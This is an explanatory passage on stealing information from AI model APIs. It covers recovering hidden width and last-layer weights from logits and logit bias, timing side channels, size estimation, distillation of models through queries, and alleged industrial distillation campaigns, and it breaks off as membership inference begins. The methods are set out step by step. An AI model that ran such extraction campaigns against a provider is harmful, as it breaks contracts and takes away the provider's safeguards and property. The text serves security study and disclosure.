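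A model's hidden dimension d, or width, is usually far smaller than its vocabulary. The open model Llama 3.1 8B computes 128,256 logits from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and anyone who sees enough of them can work out d. Wider models tend to have more parameters, so the width is a clue to a model's size.

### Counting the dimensions

Take a toy model with four tokens and d = 2. The table shows W and the logits for three prompts.

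| Token | Weights in W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits gets four numbers per prompt. But the third prompt's logits equal the second's minus the first's, and any further prompt's logits would be a multiple of the first column plus a multiple of the second. If d were 3, at most three prompts could give independent logits. The attacker can therefore keep sending prompts until each new set of logits is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets, called the rank, is then d, as long as the model's hidden vectors use all d dimensions.

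Log-probabilities work too, because the constant that separates them from the logits disappears when the attacker subtracts one token's value from all the others.

Real answers contain rounding errors, so none is an exact combination of the others. Attackers therefore use the singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and gives each a singular value that measures how far the vectors extend along it. For the three columns of logits above, the singular values are 8.9, 4.0 and 0. If rounding changed the last logit from 5 to 5.01, the third value would be about 0.002, but the large drop after the second value would still show that d is 2.

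In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models with known widths of up to 8,192. The estimated width was exact or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model's hidden vectors effectively use only 757 dimensions.

The width is also easy to find when the logits are noisy. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random noise to the logits of a toy model with width d = 64. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the biggest drop in the singular values came after the 64th.

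### Recovering the last layer

The same logits reveal most of W. In the toy model, the first two columns of logits form a matrix of the same shape as W, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Multiplying this matrix by the hidden vector (−1, 1) gives exactly the third prompt's logits. The attacker's matrix and hidden vectors both differ from the model's, but multiplying them produces the same logits.

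Different pairs of last-layer weights W and hidden states can produce the same logits, so an attacker can learn W from logits only up to a linear transformation. This leaves d² numbers undetermined, where d is the size of the hidden state. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 17 million, compared with 525 million weights in the last layer.

Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Khilar fitted this ellipsoid in the toy model and recovered W up to a rotation. The method has to find d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and gets one equation from each prompt, so it needs 2,080 prompts for d = 64 and 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Carlini and colleagues also showed that recovery up to a rotation is possible, but they had no efficient way to do it.

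The layers below are much harder to recover, because they are non-linear and the rank argument no longer applies. Khilar argues that many of their weights can't be recovered from the logits. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an earlier matrix could change without affecting any output. The share is this high because the toy model's inputs varied in only eight of 64 dimensions, and a real model may use many more. An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy also doesn't need to recover weights that never affect the output.

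### How logit bias exposed hidden probabilities

The rank argument requires values for more than d tokens per prompt. When Carlini and colleagues did their research, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it let users add a bias of −100 to 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which could push almost any token into the top five.

Suppose the toy model's API returns the two highest log-probabilities, which for the first prompt belong to tokens C and B. To learn about D, the attacker adds 10 to its logit and sends the prompt again. The API now returns −0.001 for D and −7.001 for C, a difference of 7. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −3, so D's original logit was 3 below C's.

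With five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker can use one token as the reference and measure four others against it. Reading a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding only the model's hidden dimension, d, takes fewer queries because slightly more than d tokens are enough.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

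| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5-turbo dimensions. The researchers extracted the last layer of only the two oldest models and later deleted the data.

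This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information of this kind from a commercial language model. But the last layer is a small part of the model. It holds about 6.5% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody can run a language model with it alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described nearly the same method at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The API they used gave slightly different answers to the same query, as if several copies of the model were responding in turn. Each copy had its own gap between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. The researchers left those two tokens unbiased so they could tell which copy had produced each answer and avoid mixing up their results.

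"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" found that the singular values of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. The paper's guess for the model's true width is 4,096, because corrupted answers can only raise the count and developers traditionally choose powers of two. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the paper suggests a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo, or more if it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on the width. The power-of-two argument is weak, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

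### What an auditor can learn

Finlayson and colleagues also showed how customers could use logits to check which model a provider is serving. The set of logits a model can produce depends on W, so that set works as a fingerprint. They compared one output from a version of Pythia-70m, a small open model, with versions saved earlier and later in training. The output fitted only the version that had produced it.

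A customer could therefore detect unannounced changes. If the answers to a fixed prompt change but still fit the old fingerprint, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the provider has changed the last layer.

Someone who knows the fingerprint also needs fewer queries to get each new full set of probabilities. In the toy model, C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so two logits determine the other two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the number of queries falls from 20,000 to about 800.

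### The end of logit bias

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they discovered the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until they realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on its API.

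The restriction increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not prevent it. A user who has logit bias but no log-probabilities can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers didn't need to change their APIs, because customers gained more from being able to check on a provider than the provider lost by revealing a model's width. They also pointed out that removing logit bias would prevent customers from using it legitimately. But according to Ellis and colleagues, by July 2026 most commercial APIs no longer offered logit bias and returned a log-probability only for the token the model had chosen.

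### One log-probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues designed their attack, NightVision, for these restricted APIs. The rank argument needs a table with values for the same tokens under every prompt, but the attacker can no longer choose which tokens to see and has to wait for each one to appear by chance.

The attack therefore uses prompts that make the model spread probability across many possible next tokens. Strings of five random characters from different scripts work well. With one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability, and raising the temperature to 2 reduced this to 14%. With a more predictable prompt, the top 100 still had 34% at that temperature.

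NightVision sends each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times. It then discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing values until the remaining table is complete. The singular values of this table decline gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the software looks for a bend in the curve and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

Across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For the hardest ones, it was off by 49% to 64%. The method clearly failed on Llama 3.1 8B, because even a million draws per prompt didn't reveal enough tokens, and the software searched for the hidden dimension between 1,655 and 3,077 when the true value was 4,096.

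The attack needs at least 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost at least $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. At about 40 tokens per call, it would also take five billion calls, or 19 months at 100 calls per second. When NightVision got within 30% of the right width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have.

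That is a lot for a rough estimate, especially since widths are fairly predictable. All but one of the dense models with 7 to 10 billion parameters that Ellis and colleagues list have a width of 4,096. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.) Someone who knew the approximate size of such a model could guess its width more accurately than the attack measured it for Llama. NightVision shows that removing logit bias didn't completely hide the width but was effective in practice. More efficient versions of the attack may exist, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge.

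### Response times

NightVision estimates the number of layers in a model from the time a server takes to respond. Response time is a side channel, meaning that it leaks information through something other than the answer. Carlini and colleagues had excluded timing from their threat model.

Before a language model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. In each layer, it compares every token with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. For long prompts, this work takes up most of the time. For a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens, the response time is roughly

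time = β × L × n² × d + α

The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software. The attacker estimates them by timing open models whose L and d are public, then sends prompts of different lengths to the target and measures how quickly the time grows with n².

Suppose it grows 1.5 times as fast as for an open model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The target's L × d is then 1.5 × 32 × 4,096, or 196,608. If the target's width is also 4,096, it has 48 layers, but an attacker who wrongly estimated the width as 3,072 would calculate 64.

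The attacker can then estimate the number of parameters. For a vocabulary of V tokens and the proportions of a typical Llama model, the formula is approximately

parameters = 2Vd + 13Ld²

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives the correct count of 8.03 billion parameters. An error in d partly cancels out here because timing determines the product L × d. In the example, the width is 25% too low and the layer count is a third too high, so the second term is only 25% too low.

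For models with more than 3 billion parameters, NightVision's average error was about 53% for both the number of layers and the number of parameters, assuming the attacker already had an accurate width. When NightVision used its own width estimates on a set of larger models, the average error in the number of parameters was about 65%. For smaller models the errors were often over 100%, because comparisons between tokens don't dominate their response time.

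The timing stage needs only about 10 million tokens, and more data did little to improve it. It may not work on a commercial service, where batching and splitting a model across several chips could add delays that the formula ignores. In these tests, each model ran on a single GPU and handled one request at a time. Ellis and colleagues did find similar errors when the open models and the target ran on two different types of GPU.

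### Estimating size from obscure facts

An attacker can also estimate a model's size from ordinary text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, does this by asking a model obscure questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a particular computer scientist works on. A model can't deduce such facts from general knowledge, so it has to store them. Earlier research suggests that language models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about nine bits, so at two bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such dates.

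This limit is too loose to give a useful estimate by itself. Li instead asked 93 open models of known size 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and later dropped 89 questions that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. A closed model's size can then be estimated by finding the size at which open models typically get the same score.

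When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some estimates were much worse, such as 490 billion parameters for a model with 70 billion, and 18 billion for one with 109 billion. The 90% range for a new model therefore runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

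| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The figures above a trillion are even less certain than these ranges suggest, because only two of the open models were that large.

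A score ten points lower reduces the size estimate by a factor of more than four. Li's scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so models that decline to answer when they are unsure get lower estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

The estimate also assumes that the closed model learned about as many facts per parameter as the open ones did. Some evidence supports this, since open models released between 2023 and 2026 showed no clear improvement in factual recall at a given size. But a low score is weak evidence that a model is small, because the choice of training text can also lower factual recall. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.3% on one set of factual questions after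 training on ordinary text and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) aims only for a conservative lower bound on a model's size. The method gives a model fragments of well-known texts and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. The same method can also test which of two models is larger.

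Both methods are far cheaper than NightVision's search for the width. Li's needs about 1,300 questions per model, few enough for one person to ask through an ordinary account, and a provider can't block them by removing log-probabilities or logit bias.

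## How much of a model's ability can be copied by training on its answers?

To copy a model's abilities, an attacker needs more than its width and size. They can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and the two models are known as the teacher and the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. An outsider can do much the same through queries, though usually without knowing the teacher's architecture or training data.

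### Labels, scores and text

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Write f_k(x) for the teacher's score for class k on input x, and g_k(x) for the student's. The loss for one query depends on what the service returns:

- Only the label c: −ln g_c(x)
- All the scores: −Σ_k f_k(x) ln g_k(x)
- A text of tokens y₁ to y_T: −Σ_t ln g(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1))

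In the last formula, g is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens.

The mail filter gave one message scores of 0.705 for fraud, 0.260 for advertising and 0.035 for ordinary mail. Suppose the student gives it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the attacker receives only the label "fraud", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training can keep reducing it until the student's fraud score reaches 1. If the attacker receives all three scores, the loss is 0.754, and training can reduce it only to 0.714, where the student's scores equal the filter's. The student therefore also learns from the scores that this message looks somewhat like advertising.

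Each token of a generated answer serves as a label for training the student, so one query that returns 500 tokens supplies 500 labels. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25), or 2.30. If the service samples tokens at temperature 1, the average loss over many answers approaches the loss that the service's full probabilities would give. With enough text, the student can therefore learn probabilities that the service never returns.

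### Copying a bird classifier without birds

A low loss shows only that the student imitates the teacher on the inputs the attacker sent. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how closely those inputs need to match the teacher's field. They trained four image classifiers as teachers and sent each one 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The copies started as networks already trained on ImageNet and learned from each teacher's full list of scores.

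| What the target classifies | Target's classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Five stages of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The bird classifier scores every photograph for each species, even a photograph of a ladder. A ladder's scores are meaningless as answers, but they depend on the shapes and colours the classifier responds to, which is probably why the copy could learn from them. When the attacker had the target's own training pictures, the copy did only slightly better, reaching 70.3%.

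Choosing queries selectively helped when relevant pictures were available. In one test, the researchers mixed the targets' training pictures into a pool of 2.2 million and favoured categories on which the target gave confident answers. The bird copy needed 10,000 queries to match the 68.3% that random selection reached with 60,000. With only unrelated photographs, the same approach usually gained little. It failed on the eye-disease classifier because that model was confident about every picture, so its confidence could not guide the choice of queries.

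An attacker without suitable pictures can generate artificial ones, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such attacks take millions of queries instead of thousands.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that recognised facial characteristics, using $30 worth of queries. The copies performed 76% to 82% as well as the service. The researchers had no independent test set, so they built one from the service's answers and screened it by hand. The scores therefore partly measure fidelity, or how closely the copies agree with the service.

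Much of these copies' ability came from the model the attacker started with. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes a later test by Atli and colleagues in which the method worked well even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's, as long as both models had started from pretrained networks.

### Nonsense questions for BERT

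Language models made this head start more valuable. Google released the language model BERT publicly, and developers commonly fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further on a particular task. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues assumed that both the service and the attacker fine-tuned BERT. The attacker had none of the service's training data and sent it either random words or text from Wikipedia. The paper estimated the attack's costs from Google's prices.

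| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from or contradict another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
| The same questions, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% |

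The review copy scored 89.6% with about 6,700 Wikipedia queries, far fewer than the table suggests it needed. The copies for yes/no questions were weaker than they look, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The cheap copy gained only about a third of the target's advantage over that rule, and the expensive one about three quarters.

Krishna and colleagues had to give their random words some structure. For the task with two sentences, they made the second by replacing three words of the first, because real pairs often share words. For questions about a passage, they drew words from the passage and put a word such as "what" in front.

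Withholding the scores lowered the accuracy of the copies trained on Wikipedia text by less than one percentage point. In *Knockoff Nets*, returning only labels from the 256-class classifier cut the copies' accuracy to between 76% and 84% of the original figure. The number of classes may explain part of the difference, because a label leaves out much less information when there are only two or three classes.

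The copies learned the task better than the target's quirks. When Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the question-answering model that differed only in their random starting points, the versions' answers overlapped by about 90% on real test questions but only 41% on random words. The answers of a copy trained on random words also overlapped with its target's by only about 50% on new random-word questions, though this would not matter to an attacker who wanted a useful product.

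### Style without knowledge

A chatbot performs many tasks, so an attacker has to choose which ones the queries should cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted publicly. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

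On tests with known answers, however, training on the conversations did not improve the models' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and adding more conversations didn't help. Training on a separate set of 6,000 short questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated to resemble a particular factual test, worked much better. The table gives scores on that test.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
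|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so targeted training closed seven of the 11 points between it and the larger model.

The copies had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original open model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the copy trained on the most data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the copy's. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily mistake a confident, tidy answer for a correct one.

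Gudibande and colleagues conclude that starting from a better base model helps much more than collecting more answers. They argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, and that the small amount of fine-tuning data can't replace what a larger model learned from the web. However, their experiment does not set a general limit on distillation. Part of the drop in factual scores came from a mismatch between the conversational training data and the test format. They also used only simple ways of choosing data, and left open whether broad imitation would work with a far larger and more varied set of answers.

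### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Someone who can collect those steps can train a student model on how the teacher reached an answer, as well as on the answer itself.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many teacher-student pairs and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than a teacher with 32 billion. Pairing DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with a student of 3 billion parameters often gave poor results. Teachers from unfamiliar model families also tended to do worse.

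One explanation is that a weak student can't follow the teacher's steps. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and checked whether they could finish it. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9%. Yet distillation improved mathematics and coding most consistently in students with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Each student's teacher was the next larger model in the same series, so the larger students may have had less to learn.

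*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) isolates the effect of a reasoning teacher more directly. Two 8-billion-parameter teachers, only one of them trained for reasoning, labelled the same 401 articles for students with fewer than a billion parameters. On three checks of the summaries, the reasoning teacher's student scored 76.2 and the other student 57.0, mostly because the first student's takeaways were more specific. On the 22 short articles, though, the reasoning teacher's students produced fewer faithful summaries, scoring 55 to the other students' 74. A larger third teacher produced the best classifier of the three but the least faithful summaries of short articles.

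Some of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from writing longer answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) studies models that learn from versions of themselves. Students that learned from a version with its thinking mode on wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, even with their own thinking mode off. Models often do better on hard problems when they write more steps, so higher scores don't prove that a student has learned a new way to reason. The same could happen when the teacher belongs to another company, but this experiment didn't test that.

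There is also some evidence that students learn to focus on the same reasoning steps as their teachers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared how a teacher and a student from a different model family distributed their attention over the sentences of 128 reasoning texts. After distillation, the two models' attention matched more closely on which sentences were important. This measures similarity inside the models and doesn't establish that the student solves problems the same way.

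### Traits that the text doesn't mention

A student can also acquire tendencies that nobody would notice in the training text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to have opposite attitudes to risk. In a test where an AI manager must choose between its business goals and avoiding harm to people, one version avoided the harm 25% of the time and the other 56%. The two versions scored almost the same on a general reasoning test.

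Both versions then answered the same academic questions, which had nothing to do with safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Students trained on these answers improved at the task and also moved towards their teacher's attitude. Granite students, which came from a different model family, avoided harm 28% of the time when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and 52% of the time when trained on the other teacher's. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used Mistral models as teachers, and the Granite students barely differed.

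Much of the signal was in about 2% of the text, where one teacher chose a token that the other would not have, often an ordinary word such as "how". When the researchers excluded these tokens from the loss, the difference between the two Granite students fell from 23 percentage points to about ten. Excluding the same number of random tokens did not reduce the difference.

Cloud and colleagues started this line of research with an experiment they reported in 2025, which *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes. They instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then preferred owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

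The effect seems to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with open models and kept only outputs made up entirely of three-digit numbers. They found that the effect depended on LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It was strongest when this set was of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the hidden prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the hidden prompt used in training and 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training.

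Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable channel, which fairly describes the experiments with numbers. That instability doesn't refute Tang and Yen's result, because their student models learned from full answers to real questions, and some came from a different model family than their teacher. An attacker who distils a model may therefore copy its unwanted tendencies along with its skills, though Tang and Yen had deliberately trained the tendency they measured.

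### Evidence that companies collected answers

Developers have accused competitors of distilling their commercial models on a large scale. The accusations combine three claims, each with different evidence: that a competitor collected the outputs, that it trained a model on them, and that this training accounts for that model's ability.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

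| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Anthropic can count the queries that reach its servers, but it has to rely more on inference to decide who sent them and why. It says it used internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify the totals or the names. The traffic is also hard to sort because, according to Anthropic, the collectors used resellers, one of which mixed their queries with those of unrelated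 customers.

Other companies made similar claims that month. In a letter of 12 February to the House committee on competition with China, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American developers. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had gone beyond collecting reasoning steps and were also generating, cleaning and ranking training data. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. These claims are also based on the companies' interpretations of their own traffic.

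### Evidence that developers trained on them

Collecting a model's answers doesn't prove that anyone trained on them. A company might use a rival's model to test its own, or to write code. Anthropic's best evidence of a link to training concerns MiniMax. Anthropic says that the timing of the queries matched MiniMax's public product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This would fit with gathering training data, but it doesn't show which answers went into a finished model.

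In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), a joint advisory, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies also link particular student models to their teachers, saying, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

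The entry for DeepSeek contains an error, or at least a serious ambiguity. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They also say R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek couldn't have used either model during the stated period, or to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, since the company kept updating them, but the dates would still be wrong. Moonshot's list has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. In both entries, the agencies list models and skills but don't explain how investigators traced outputs into a particular training run.

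The agencies may well have evidence they can't publish, but a reader can't tell whether the mistaken dates come from careless editing or weak attribution.

Some of the clearest evidence of training on other models' answers comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November 2026 report, which Khaleej Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and building 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

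These papers are public, and the researchers had no obvious reason to falsely report using American models. The papers establish that Chinese developers train on those models' outputs, but not that the companies ran the covert campaigns in the advisory, or that a particular flagship model depended on them. A model's style is also weak evidence of what it was trained on. Gudibande and colleagues found tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations on public websites, so a developer could train on some of them without querying ChatGPT.

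### China's reply and American proposals

China's commerce ministry denied the September advisory's allegations and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The foreign ministry called the accusations false. According to the November Reuters report, Chinese officials at a July meeting had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

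Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so a customer who does this may break a contract. Some American politicians want heavier penalties. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft bill from Representative Bill Huizenga, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly query and copy American models, and to consider sanctioning them and adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The House China committee separately recommended treating model extraction as industrial espionage. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against covert distillation that amounts to theft.

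Critics see a double standard, because American developers face many lawsuits over their own use of other people's work. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about more than seven million pirated books.

Part of the argument for penalties is that copies lose the original model's safeguards. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep them, but reports no test of this in its post. The experimental evidence is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's conversations made open models less toxic, because they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Tang and Yen trained student models on data without any refusals, and the teachers' attitudes had no consistent effect on whether the students complied with harmful requests. Whether a copy keeps the safeguards may therefore depend on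 which answers the developer collects.

### How much of the ability comes from the teacher?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. None of the three gave a measurement. In their advisory, the agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to benefit. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on more ChatGPT conversations did not improve a model's knowledge or coding.

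The 2023 researchers' largest collection had 150 million tokens. Anthropic's post doesn't give the length of the exchanges, but at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would also total 150 million tokens, and MiniMax's 13 million would total 13 billion. Collections of coding sessions could be much longer. A developer with that many answers on a few valuable skills is in a better position than the researchers were, and its approach is closer to their successful targeted experiment than to their unsuccessful broad one.

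The developer may also have a stronger base model and better ways to use the answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide a student model's training by trial and error. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate Claude's text. Gudibande and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not test it. Their results may therefore understate what a well-equipped company can gain.

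A direct test would train the same base model with and without the collected answers and compare the results. Tang and Yen could run such controlled comparisons because they had the teachers, the students and all the training data. For Kimi-K3 or R1, only the developers have what the test requires. An outsider can measure how well a finished model performs, but can't tell from its scores how well it would have performed without the teacher's answers.

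## What do the answers reveal about the training data?

A model's answers about a record sometimes reveal whether that record was in its training data, and using them to find out is called membership inference. Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the model tends to give their correct labels higher scores than it gives the correct labels of similar examples it wasn't trained on. An attacker who has a record, such as a picture and its true label, can estimate whether the model's score for that label is more likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't.

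The simplest test, proposed by Yeom and colleagues in 2018, classifies a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this on a classifier trained on 25,000 small colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Some pictures are so easy that any good classifier has a low loss on them, whether or not it trained on them.

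### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

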